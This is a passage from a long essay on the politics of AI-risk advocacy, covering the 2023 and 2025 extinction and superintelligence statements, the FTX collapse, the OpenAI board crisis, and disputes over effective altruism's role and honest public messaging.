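The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei got the statement onto front pages, and they also attracted the most suspicion. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the most common objection was that the companies were seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. A columnist in the Telegraph explained that a large company can profit from asking for oppressive rules because it can afford to comply with them, while a small competitor may be ruined. Ng's accusation about open-source AI was a version of the same charge. He also passed on an argument by Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that the talk of doom was a decoy, because regulators who spend their time on extinction have less time for privacy and antitrust law, which would cost the companies money.

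Their defenders could reply that company heads do not usually tell the public that their product may kill everybody. Roose called the position unusual, since many of these leaders were racing to build the technology faster than their competitors. Forum users added that most signatories were academics, who had no market to protect. Someone answered that a professor could also find the statement convenient, because signing it drew attention away from nearer harms the professor was contributing to and required no change of behaviour.

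Whether a company head is speaking against self-interest depends on what he asks for. Altman's proposal to license the largest models could come from sincere fear or from a wish to keep competitors out. The pause letter would have required a sacrifice from the leading laboratories, and few of their staff signed it. The statement committed no one to any action, so the signatures of the three chief executives are weak evidence that the danger is real.

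The executives' signatures are not evidence against the danger. On the most cynical view, a chief executive would sign whether or not the danger existed, so a listener learns nothing from his signature and should weigh the professors' signatures instead. Harm comes if listeners see Altman's name and dismiss the whole list. Comments on Hacker News show that some did, but not how many.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement in 2023 while working on policy at OpenAI, later recalled colleagues saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and stop the company from building it. His account fits poorly with the theory that the companies wanted people to be afraid. It is one person's memory of one company, but it suggests that a chief executive can fear AI and still plan to sell it, which makes him a poor guide to how worried people should be.

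The three men probably mattered more as messengers to their own staff. An engineer with private worries would risk little by signing a sentence the boss had signed. The archived list includes dozens of employees of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One is Rohin Shah, who had worked out in 2022 how much a funder's decisions would change if it adopted Yudkowsky's estimate.

### Later statements with a demand attached

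In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to combine a short text with a remedy. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It had 32,214 signatories when thezvi wrote about it. The first ten names shown included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but no head of a leading AI company.

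The institute had gone further than the Center for AI Safety in choosing people who disagreed on most other issues. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No individual could have reassured both parties in the same way. Soares, whose book with Yudkowsky had come out the month before, said he would have worded the statement differently but signed it because he did not want to quarrel over small differences.

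Adding a remedy drew the objections that the center had avoided in 2023. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thought the statement was silly and counterproductive. He argued that any real version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because without worldwide coordination someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and with that coordination some global body would hold almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

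The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague declarations, arguing that people need to know that others care before they can agree on a plan. He also asked why the policy Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, compared the statement to the campaign against child labour and said its supporters were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is much easier to implement. He worried about the condition that AI be proven safe, because he could not see how research would continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply rejected superintelligence for ever.

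Kokotajlo was surprised, since he imagined that the drafters had included the condition to please moderates like Ball. thezvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. Ball read the text as a draft law, while thezvi and Alexander took it as a way to show how many people agreed, and a longer list of signatories would not have settled which reading was right.

In September 2026 individual researchers drew more attention than any list, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning. Semafor reported that Hinton, echoing one of Anthropic's leading alignment scientists, had told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". The 2023 statement had not required its signatories to give a number. Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control in the very near term.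 In announcing that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, he warned that "most people could die". Some people will take the new job as proof that he means it, while others will object that the nonprofit controls a company building the technology he fears.

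## The FTX collapse and the proposals to separate AI risk from effective altruism

The Center for AI Safety could decide which signatures to print, but it could not control which movement the public associated them with. The best-known effective altruist in 2022 was Sam Bankman-Fried. When his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, failed that November, people who worked on AI risk had to decide how closely to associate with effective altruism. They argued about this throughout 2023, alongside the dispute over Yudkowsky. In both disputes, people feared that one person's disgrace would damage the reputations of everyone associated with him.

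### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill in 2012, while he was a student at MIT. According to the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), MacAskill advised him to try "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. By February 2022 Bankman-Fried was rich enough to have his own foundation, which opened the Future Fund that month to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. *Announcing the Future Fund* set out a plan to give away at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if the staff found enough good projects. The fund's interests included the safe development of AI.

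Some grants were small and practical. In July 2022 the fund gave $490,000 to a nine-week summer course on machine learning and safety for up to 100 students, and $35,000 to a retreat on AI policy. It gave much more to effective altruism's own institutions. Crary reports commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill advised Longview and helped to run the fund. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Future Fund*, the fund made about $100 million in grants in the nine months it existed.

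The FTX Future Fund's five staff resigned together when FTX failed. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had been paying for their work, and that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, an essay drafted three months later, guessed that 200 to 800 effective altruists had been badly hurt, by losing jobs or savings or by the embarrassment of having recommended grants that never arrived. The failure also left AI safety more dependent on Open Philanthropy for funding.

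The resignation notice started a long argument about who had known what. One commenter claimed that many employees had quit Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, in 2018 because of how he ran it, and that leading effective altruists had heard about this. Two people who said they had worked there replied. One thought the account was inaccurate and saw no "elaborate conspiracy". The other thought it overstated the conflict but said Bankman-Fried had shown a flagrant disregard for legal safeguards. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, a later article, adds that the departing staff warned the Centre for Effective Altruism not to trust him, and that he stayed on the board of its American branch until 2019.

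The second former employee had liked Bankman-Fried at first and noticed nothing wrong for a month or two. The employee concluded that people usually judge character well but do much worse around somebody charismatic. Bankman-Fried was an unusually appealing spokesman whom effective altruism had promoted, and he damaged it more than any awkward spokesman did. His case is relevant to the dispute over who should speak for AI risk, because people often treated charisma as the main thing Yudkowsky lacked.

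### Gebru's article

On 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and the same day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wired published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI systems. She and her colleague Margaret Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models.

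Gebru wrote that the scandal had drawn scrutiny to effective altruism, but that few people had noticed the movement's influence on AI research. In her account, effective altruists had decided that an AI apocalypse was the world's most pressing problem, and billionaires who agreed had funded companies that promised to build AI safely. Those companies then built ever larger models, which set off a race. She argued that the public got systems that produce hateful text, disinformation and child pornography, all in the name of preventing a disaster she considered hypothetical.

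Two of her examples involved FTX. Anthropic had raised $704 million, and she wrote that most of it came from effective altruist billionaires, including Bankman-Fried. An AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was sponsored by the Future Fund and was advertising $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. The fund's staff had resigned two weeks earlier.

The funding did exist, and it gave critics a reason to ask whether it had shaped what researchers studied. Gebru's claim that effective altruism caused the race is harder to establish. She linked Elon Musk and Peter Thiel to the movement partly because they had spoken at its conferences in 2013 and 2015, which shows contact but not that the movement's ideas led them to fund OpenAI. Still, some people who, unlike Gebru, feared extinction had reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI, as in the reposted dialogue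 in which Yudkowsky's warnings are blamed for helping to create it. Little of Gebru's case depended on the fraud, so she could have published nearly all of it in October, before FTX collapsed, though fewer readers would have known what effective altruism was.

The user who copied the article to the EA Forum suggested a database of major newspapers' misinformation about the movement. Someone answered that the project would remind people of Scientology, and that the careful readers whom effective altruists hoped to reach would not be swayed by such an article. A third person thought the best way to prove Gebru wrong was to work on the harms she described. None of them discussed whether AI safety should stop using effective altruism's name, but others soon did.

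### What separation could mean

A proposal to separate AI safety from effective altruism could mean changing names, organisations or funding. A charity can stop calling itself effective altruist while keeping the same staff, trustees and donors. A new AI conference can have its own organisers and still depend on a foundation that effective altruists run. Financial separation would require donors who came to AI risk by some other route, and a vote could not provide them. The proposals of 2023 therefore mostly concerned names and organisations.

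*Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, by a longtime effective altruist, explains why someone who had believed in the old arrangement might give it up. The author asks why anyone should recruit people to work on AI by first interesting them in moral philosophy and global health, and considers three answers that the movement's supporters had given.

- **Effective altruism is unusually persuasive.** The author thought its "reputational collapse" had made this less plausible.
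- **AI risk is too strange to explain directly.** This had become much less true, because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and the progress of AI itself.
- **People who come to AI for altruistic reasons are more trustworthy.** After FTX, an interest in effective altruism was a weaker sign that somebody could be trusted.

People in government also now risked their reputations by having any connection with the movement, so recruiting officials might make them less able to help. The author expected most effective altruists to be promoting their particular causes directly within a few years, and thought the movement might shrink for a time.

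The author did not think a separate AI safety community would prevent another scandal. The author blamed FTX partly on ideas that many effective altruists shared, such as a willingness to take large risks and to break ordinary rules for the greater good. A community founded by the same people would probably have the same faults. It might even be more dangerous, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone could talk themselves into worse things than fraud, including attacks on AI researchers. The author saw a new community mainly as a chance to start with better habits, and thought that simply renaming effective altruism "would be deceptive" and would not repair its reputation for long.

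Several readers doubted the essay's premise. One, who worked on surveys of the movement, said that morale had fallen only modestly after FTX and that the wider public, including students at elite American universities, had barely reacted. This reader added that AI safety had reputational weaknesses of its own, and that a new field with the same leaders and funders might look like effective altruism in disguise. Another complained that the author had relied on conversations with senior people, who had been closest to Bankman-Fried and so had the most to lose. But a later commenter announced new data showing a "clear and sizable deterioration" in several measures of the movement's health, which supports the author's view that the movement was declining, though not that it had collapsed.

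Another commenter said people were comparing a real movement with an imaginary alternative. The commenter recalled that, before effective altruism, the keynote speaker at an animal rights conference had argued against choosing tactics by how many animals they helped. The commenter credited effective altruists with improving that field, partly by making some grants depend on how organisations treated their staff.

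Readers also disagreed about whether the movement had helped to cause the fraud. One compared it to somebody who lends a friend a car that the friend uses in a robbery, and thought Bankman-Fried would have started a crypto exchange and cheated its customers anyway. Another argued that effective altruists were perhaps ten thousand of the world's roughly ten billion people, yet accounted for about one in ten of history's worst frauds, which is 100,000 times their share of the population. The arithmetic is correct but proves almost nothing, because the commenter picked the group after learning who the fraudster was. If Bankman-Fried's high school has ten thousand living alumni, the same calculation gives the same result for them. The commenter's better evidence was that Bankman-Fried went into finance after talking to effective altruists, and that effective altruists provided most of Alameda's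 early money and staff.

### The working group of 2023

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited seven people to discuss whether effective altruism should recruit less under its own name and more for particular causes. The seven, who included MacAskill, came from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The group met twice and then answered an anonymous survey. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports the results. Members rated their agreement with each proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. The counts below show how many of the eight were on each side.

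| Proposal | For | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace at least one effective altruism conference with one on existential or AI risk | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund promising AI safety community-building generously | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid big media campaigns about effective altruism for now | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Make 80,000 Hours more explicit about its focus on existential risk | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hold only conferences about particular causes | 3 | 0 | 5 |
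| Rename the EA Forum without "EA" | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Stop funding organisers of effective altruism groups | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The group wanted to build new things for AI safety without removing the effective altruism name from existing ones. One suggestion for the forum was "MoreGood", after LessWrong. Members rated the damage from FTX between 3 and 6, with an average of 4.5, on a scale where 5 was moderate and 10 catastrophic. These ratings fit poorly with the idea of a reputational collapse. Most members had built their careers on the brand they were rating, but they also knew more about it than almost anyone else and had collected a little evidence on how important audiences saw it.

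Six of the eight agreed that a significant part of the movement's outreach problematically understated how far concern about existential risk motivated it. This complaint was unrelated to Bankman-Fried. A student who comes to a talk about doing good and is steered towards AI may feel misled even if everything in the talk is true. A more explicit name would warn the student in advance.

A reader was worried that some people had voted against making 80,000 Hours more explicit, because the reader thought FTX should have taught the movement to be open about its motives. The charity's web director, who had not been in the group that voted, replied that its page on the world's problems already ranked existential risks first and explained why, but conceded that the front page and the opening article had much less about this.

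Other readers objected to the people Berger had chosen for the group. No member came from an organisation focused on animal welfare or global poverty, though the group's advice would affect both causes. Someone questioned why a funder was leading a discussion about the movement's future. A member of the New York group feared that funders would pay for new AI organisations and let established local groups decline, despite those groups' years of experience running events and advising people.

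The survey had no authority, and members had been told to answer quickly without thinking too hard. But Open Philanthropy's team for this kind of work was already planning to spend a larger share of its budget on particular causes and a smaller share on effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism was also exploring a conference on existential risk.

### Two communities that overlap

On 18 September, *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023) drew AI safety as one of several fields that overlapped with effective altruism until about 2022, and then as a much larger field that covered more of effective altruism. Tom Barnes preferred a future in which the two grew in different directions, with AI safety expanding among people who study and build AI, and effective altruism expanding into other causes. Effective altruists would then relate to AI safety as they already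 did to global health, a field full of people who had never heard of effective altruism. He stressed that he was very uncertain.

Michael Plant replied that effective altruism was something like a university or a signpost, which people use to find out where they can do good before doing it. His reply brought out a weakness in the comparison with global health. That field and animal welfare existed before the movement and did not depend on it, but AI safety could become similarly independent only if it found enough people and money elsewhere.

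Barnes had written the post after filling in a survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of the movement's leaders. On a seven-point scale, the average agreement among the people invited was 5.4 that most AI safety outreach should not present effective altruist ideas, and 5.6 that most effective altruist outreach should discuss AI safety. This arrangement could work well for AI safety, but it would leave people who care mainly about malaria with a movement that is still largely about AI and has less help from AI people in maintaining it.

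The benefits of separation to AI safety were easier to see. An official or an engineer could take up the subject without feeling they had joined a movement, and a scandal at a cryptocurrency firm would not count against them. One commenter on the working group's results thought AI safety had been hidden behind "donating 10% and going vegan", and that this put off people who might have worked on it. But another pointed out that the hundreds of millions of dollars available for AI safety existed largely because some donors had first accepted effective altruism's principles.

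A later essay on the EA Forum made a subtler objection. Its author accepted that not everyone in AI safety needed to talk about effective altruism, but feared that people who dropped its questions would forget why they had chosen to work on AI. The author had repeatedly met graduates of a well-known introductory AI safety course who were impressive on paper and would presumably get jobs in the field, but who seemed never to have heard of existential risk. If an organisation recruits widely by avoiding the subject of extinction, its new staff may steer it towards other problems, leaving it with more influence but less interest in using that influence for its original purpose. The example is anecdotal, but it describes a real drawback of the broad alliances that supporters of separation wanted.

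### FTX or the growth of AI?

One commenter on the working group had argued for a separate AI safety movement since before the fraud, and thought FTX was "a minor influence" compared with the growing interest in AI. In this view, the field had become too large for effective altruism, and people who wanted to discuss AI had few other places to go.

The dates can't show whether the bankruptcy or ChatGPT caused these changes, because ChatGPT appeared so soon after the bankruptcy that nearly everything people did afterwards followed both. The group's own report named both causes, along with the wider acceptance of AI risk. A better way to tell them apart is to compare what each would have led people to do. People who feared for their reputation would drop the effective altruism name and otherwise carry on as before, while people who had become convinced that AI was urgent would start new organisations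 or redirect old ones, and would have no particular reason to hide their past.

In March 2025 80,000 Hours decided to put its active effort into helping people work on the risks of AGI. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, attributed this to a belief that the leading companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, not to damage to a brand. Bowerman had been in the working group two years before, and the charity was now doing more than the group had voted for. Individuals, meanwhile, were becoming oddly reluctant to admit any connection to effective altruism. Progress in AI seems to explain what organisations did better than FTX does, but much of the change in what people called themselves seems due to FTX, though the next scandal also contributed.

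### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, two weeks after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and the company rehired Altman five days after his dismissal. By Monday 20 November, effective altruism was already in the headlines. Roberts (2023) began *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* by pointing out that, for the second November in a row, a famous start-up founded by a man called Sam had imploded.

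The next day Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) called the affair the movement's "second major crisis in a year". It said that three of the six board members had deep ties to effective altruism, and that a fourth, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had broadly sympathetic views on AI. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had given millions to related causes, told Semafor that the world should not rely on such voluntary arrangements to govern AI companies. The article also argued that people in AI safety were isolated from outside experts and seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms".

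*Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* disputed the count a day later. The author agreed that two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had strong connections to the movement. The third person on Semafor's list, Adam D'Angelo, ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The evidence for his ties was that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and voiced concerns about AI. None of the longtime effective altruists the author asked thought D'Angelo was one. Toner had been mentioned 87 times on the EA Forum, McCauley 24 times and D'Angelo not at all. The author also noted that Bankman-Fried had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, with $10 million, which Semafor's article did not disclose.

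Four directors voted to remove Altman. If two were effective altruists, they still needed the votes of the other two, who had helped found companies worth billions of dollars. So it is hard to blame the decision on a clique of inexperienced idealists. The author suggested that the case was nearly the reverse of FTX, since Bankman-Fried had answered to almost nobody, whereas a board had tried to restrain Altman and failed.

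On 22 November BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the chief executive of the AI company Cohere had criticised effective altruism's "self righteousness" in a letter to his staff. Two days later McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that a fervent belief had split Silicon Valley, and their headline and abstract traced OpenAI's crisis to effective altruism. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* described an industry split between "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, and "boomers", who wanted to press ahead with AI. The press was now placing researchers who feared AI on the effective altruists' side, even if they had no part in the movement.

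EA Forum users argued about whether any of this coverage still concerned FTX. One user searched for "Effective Altruism OpenAI" and reported that every leading result mentioned the fraud, but one of those results, Gebru's article, was a year older than the crisis. Another user searched Twitter and found no reference to FTX until the thirty-sixth post. Most of the complaints there were about utilitarian philosophy or strange views on AI. The first user sorted by date instead and found three references in ten. These searches were not careful studies, but they suggest that journalists mentioned FTX whenever they had to explain effective altruism, while people who disliked the movement online had plenty of other reasons.

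The OpenAI crisis hurt AI safety in a way that FTX had not. Bankman-Fried's fraud concerned cryptocurrency, so AI researchers could fairly say it had nothing to do with them. But the OpenAI board's purpose was to make sure that AI benefited humanity, so critics of regulation could present Altman's dismissal as an example of what happens when people worried about AI get power. In 2025 a forum commenter wrote that people in the technology industry still widely believed, wrongly in the commenter's view, that the board had acted for effective altruist reasons.

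### Calling oneself EA-adjacent

Two months before the crisis, OpenAI had told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists". The statement looked absurd once reporters had examined Toner's and McCauley's careers, and it was an early example of a habit that spread. People who had worked for the movement's organisations, taken its grants or attended its conferences began to call themselves "EA-adjacent" or said that they did not use labels. *It's the EA-Adjacent Forum now*, an April Fools' Day post by the EA Forum's staff, mocked the habit by announcing a new name for the site because they were "not really comfortable calling ourselves" effective altruists. The working group had seriously considered renaming the site.

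The dispute became serious in March 2025, when Wired published an article about Anthropic. In it, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was not a theme there. Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and Askell had been married to MacAskill.

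*Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, posted on the EA Forum on 30 March, took its title from the OpenAI board's explanation for dismissing Altman. It listed many more connections between Anthropic and effective altruism. Daniela's brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, had been the 43rd person to sign the movement's best-known pledge to give money away, and Askell the 67th. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had all invested early. Several people chosen to oversee the company had led organisations in or close to the movement. The author would have been satisfied with a sentence acknowledging that many of Anthropic's staff shared the movement's principles, and did not want the company to call itself effective altruist. The author now trusted Anthropic less to be honest about more important things.

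An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist agreed that the company should be less evasive, but thought that the quotations alone were misleading and that anyone would look bad after a journalist had searched their past for the most awkward contrast. Other commenters quoted the Amodei–Karnofsky wedding website, which had praised effective altruism in 2017, and some thought quoting it was unfair. One person who had tried to hire leaders for the movement said candidates had turned down jobs because they did not want the forum discussing their private lives. In a later interview, Amodei compared her position to sharing some of a political ideology's views without belonging to a party, which several readers found a fairer description.

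A writer on Substack blamed people's evasiveness about their ties to effective altruism on the shock of FTX's collapse. Effective altruists had seen a student hobby become a movement with tens of billions of dollars, then lost more than half the money and their most famous member in a few days. The writer thought they had come to believe that everyone held them responsible, when most people had barely heard of them. The writer recommended saying something like "I was involved for several years and still like many of the ideas", because anyone who asks about a connection probably knows about it already, and a shifty answer makes it seem worse than it is.

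Calling oneself "adjacent" also worsens the reputational problem for people who still call themselves effective altruists. Suppose a hundred people are publicly known as effective altruists and five of them are disreputable. If seventy-five of the respectable ones start calling themselves adjacent, the disreputable share rises from 5% to 20%, though nobody's behavior has changed. Each person who leaves gains a little, while the reputation of those who remain suffers. A commenter on the Anthropic post described the movement's name as a common resource that people had used for funding and recruitment and then declined to maintain.

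Some people call themselves "adjacent" to effective altruism for reasons other than hiding their ties to it. One commenter had discovered the movement because of the FTX scandal, gave 5% of their income to effective charities, disagreed with utilitarianism and had never been to a conference, so the label fit exactly. Another had stopped using the movement's name after losing confidence in its leaders over a matter other than FTX. Others said that effective altruists had public views on whether anyone should build AGI, and that Anthropic's staff plainly disagreed with many of them. One forum writer thought that distance also protected effective altruism. Bankman-Fried had used the movement to improve his image and damaged its reputation when he fell, so the writer was relieved that Anthropic, which might one day have a scandal of its own, was not using the movement in the same way.

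These defences excuse somebody who declines to be called an effective altruist, because people may describe their own identity as they like, but they do not excuse a misleading answer about what somebody has done, such as where they worked or who paid them. Critics of AI regulation can look up these facts, and reporters will compare the answer with the public record. Misleading answers about their own past damage advocates more than most people, because advocates are asking the public to believe their account of an unfamiliar danger.

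### The position in 2026

Individuals have dropped the name "effective altruism" more easily than the public has forgotten it. The EA Forum kept its name. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, the former head of its team explained in 2026 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had concentrated on growth and given the site much less staff time. In January of that year, Levine (2026), in *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism*, still introduced FTX to his Bloomberg readers as a company with a distinctive charitable mission. Hegseth attacked effective altruism during his department's dispute with Anthropic, even though the company's president had disowned the term.

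Organisations have moved further apart, but not quite as Barnes hoped. Some local and university groups have replaced "effective altruism" with "AI safety" in their names, and AI safety has gained support from donors as a field in its own right. But 80,000 Hours, which once helped people in the movement choose between causes, now focuses mostly on AI. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI*, a forum user complained that the charity had announced this without public consultation, and wondered which organisation would be next. In this case, AI safety became the main focus of one of effective altruism's most important institutions rather than separating from the movement, and the charity still had to explain the change to people who had come for something else.

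Money remains the closest tie between AI safety and effective altruism, and the tie may be getting stronger. By 2025 Anthropic's co-founders had reportedly promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. A commenter on the candour dispute estimated that effective altruists and people who broadly agreed with them might hold $5 billion to $30 billion of its stock, far more than the Future Fund ever planned to spend. Another commenter pointed out that this created a conflict of interest. People who hoped to receive the money might go easy on Anthropic, be especially hard on OpenAI, or favour policies that suited one company. Even if they did none of these things, an official who knew about the shares could reasonably suspect them of bias. The movement's earlier dependence on FTX had not raised the same problem, because the movement had never claimed to advise governments on cryptocurrency.

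## Objections to telling others how to speak about AI risk

Some people wanted Yudkowsky to soften his manner, and some wanted AI safety to drop the name of effective altruism. Both groups thought that some of those who feared AI could, and should, influence how the others presented the danger. Many in the community disagreed, for reasons that had little to do with whether Yudkowsky was a good speaker.

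### Too many speakers to coordinate

In the EA Forum thread on the TIME article, one commenter doubted that AI safety would ever have a single public strategy, because AI affects everyone and many of the people who would weigh in had never heard of the forum. The commenter expected people who feared extinction but disagreed with Yudkowsky to publish views that partly contradicted his. The commenter hoped all these people would keep talking to each other, but did not think this would produce message discipline, "nor should it".

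The commenter also thought that one advocate could lose credibility without harming the rest. The harm might have spread when the public had seen only a few major articles on the subject. But Hinton, Marcus, Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were now all talking about the risks, so a reader who thought little of Yudkowsky could listen to someone else. People might still lump all the advocates together, but the commenter thought this was becoming less likely.

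The prediction about discipline was right. Nobody in the community could have controlled when Hinton resigned or what he said afterwards. An organisation can control who speaks for it, as the Center for AI Safety did when it dismissed Sherman, but he remained free to speak for himself. The prediction about credibility was too hopeful. How much one advocate harms the others depends on how many of them a listener has heard of, and opponents influence that. When the founders of Mechanize attacked the case for AI risk in 2025, they still chose Yudkowsky's book as their target.

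An advocate can also do harm without being famous. Eli Tyre, who had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating grants, described how in a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a LessWrong post from October 2023. In his account, some enthusiastic newcomers meet congressional staff and propose, say, a licensing system for AI, without knowing which proposals are politically possible. The staff listen politely and laugh about it later. When an established group brings a similar proposal six months later, the staff already associate it with the newcomers they laughed at. Even those who recognize that the idea is good know that their colleagues are laughing at it.

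Tyre thought this "poisoning the well" was real, because people in government have little time and judge an idea partly by who supports it. His example was invented, and he said he was not closely involved himself. Still, it offers a plausible account of how Yudkowsky's reputation could keep a colleague from being heard, which none of his critics could explain in April. It also weakens the reassurance that each advocate matters less as their number grows, because more advocates also means more people who could spoil a proposal.

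### Publicity and honesty

The objection from honesty is older than the TIME article. In *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021), Anna Salamon distinguished managing PR from protecting one's honour or reputation. Someone managing PR tries to predict which words will upset people, especially journalists, and avoids those words. Because there is no fixed standard to meet, the speaker starts to fear imagined dangers and ends up communicating very little. Someone protecting their honour or reputation tries to meet a particular standard and to be known for meeting it, like the Lannisters in *Game of Thrones*, who always pay their debts. People can usually tell whether they have acted honourably, but they think they need a consultant to tell them whether something is bad PR. Salamon suggested replacing the word "PR" with "reputation" to see whether the problem became clearer.

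Salamon's distinction helps sort the complaints about Yudkowsky. A critic who tells him not to insult people who have just begun to worry about AI is proposing a standard, which he could accept and check for himself. If the critic instead tells him that angry commentators keep quoting him, that only reports a reaction, and he could go on trying to avoid such reactions indefinitely. His clothes are harder to classify. They annoy some viewers, but dressing soberly for a public debate is also an old convention, and Salamon counted such conventions as honour, giving the example of a gentleman in 1800 who fought a duel to uphold one.

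One reader with a postgraduate diploma in public relations objected to the argument, pointing out that the profession defines its work as looking after reputation. Another said that PR advisers often just tell clients not to say anything stupid, which many clients need to hear. Salamon conceded that caring about honour would bring most, but not all, of the benefits of PR. She compared the concept of PR to a skilled but sleazy used-car salesman whom one may have to deal with if nobody else is selling a car.

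In the 2022 argument over "Death with Dignity", a commenter with public relations experience complained that Salamon had never explained what was wrong with hiring professionals. The commenter thought that honesty differed from frankness, and that a group could filter its official statements while its members spoke freely in private. That arrangement suits a company but not a community that has no official voice and argues on public websites.

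Salamon was mainly concerned with how caution affects the speaker, while *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, by Connor Leahy and Gabe, was about how it affects other advocates. Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture and wanted all progress towards AGI to stop. He and Gabe had met many people who privately agreed but thought a stop was impossible. These people hid their real opinion and argued for milder measures so that officials would take them seriously. They did not consider this lying because they never said anything false. Leahy and Gabe answered that hiding a belief is lying if it "predictably leads people to believe false things".

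Leahy and Gabe's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities in its models would make it pause until it had better safeguards. They said that people who privately wanted a complete stop praised these policies in public. Others then told the two men that they were a minority even within AI safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could describe a moratorium as an extreme position. Cautious advocates often appeal to the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as respectable, but Leahy and Gabe replied that anyone who feels stuck in the window is part of it.

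Leahy and Gabe singled out Paul Christiano's silence as the most conspicuous. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected governments to want clearer evidence first. Another reader thought Leahy and Gabe were wrong about what people believed, because many of those they accused expected good safety rules, enforced by a regulator, to bring the risk below 10% without a complete stop. This reader, whose own p(doom) was about 35%, admitted to being friendly with many of the groups being criticized. Someone who worked with Christiano objected to the accusation of bad faith, arguing that people cannot learn from each other's words once they treat them as calculated moves.

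Those replies weaken the accusation more than the principle behind it. Tyre agreed with almost everything in the post except its definition of lying. His example was an adviser who fears an AI takeover most of all but talks to officials about AI-designed bioweapons because that danger sounds less strange. Tyre did not consider this a lie unless the adviser was asked directly about a takeover and understated those fears. But he was troubled that advisers who thought superintelligence might transform the world by 2028 were not telling the officials who could act on it.

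His test is hard to apply in practice. One reader cited a hearing at which a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, and listed things that governments could do regardless. The reader thought this misrepresented what Matheny believed. Others thought Matheny was answering the part about timing, which he may really not have known.

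Leahy and Gabe were also telling people how to speak. They wanted the leaders of research groups and foundations to announce that AGI progress should stop, and they urged readers to push people who agreed in private to say so publicly. One commenter was happy to state publicly that they would press a button to halt AGI for fifty years, but saw no need to "trot everyone out" to say the same. The objection from honesty rules out advising people to conceal a belief, but some of its supporters hold that people have a duty to declare it.

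*On Lies and Liars*, a later post by one of the pair, broadened the definition of a lie to any communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, even by accident. This creates a problem for Yudkowsky's defenders. Many readers came away from the TIME article believing that he had called for nuclear strikes, and an editor could probably have predicted it. Nobody who has followed his career would seriously accuse him of concealing his views, but under this definition, honest speakers have to consider how listeners will interpret a sentence as well as whether it is true.

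### Soares and the evidence for bluntness

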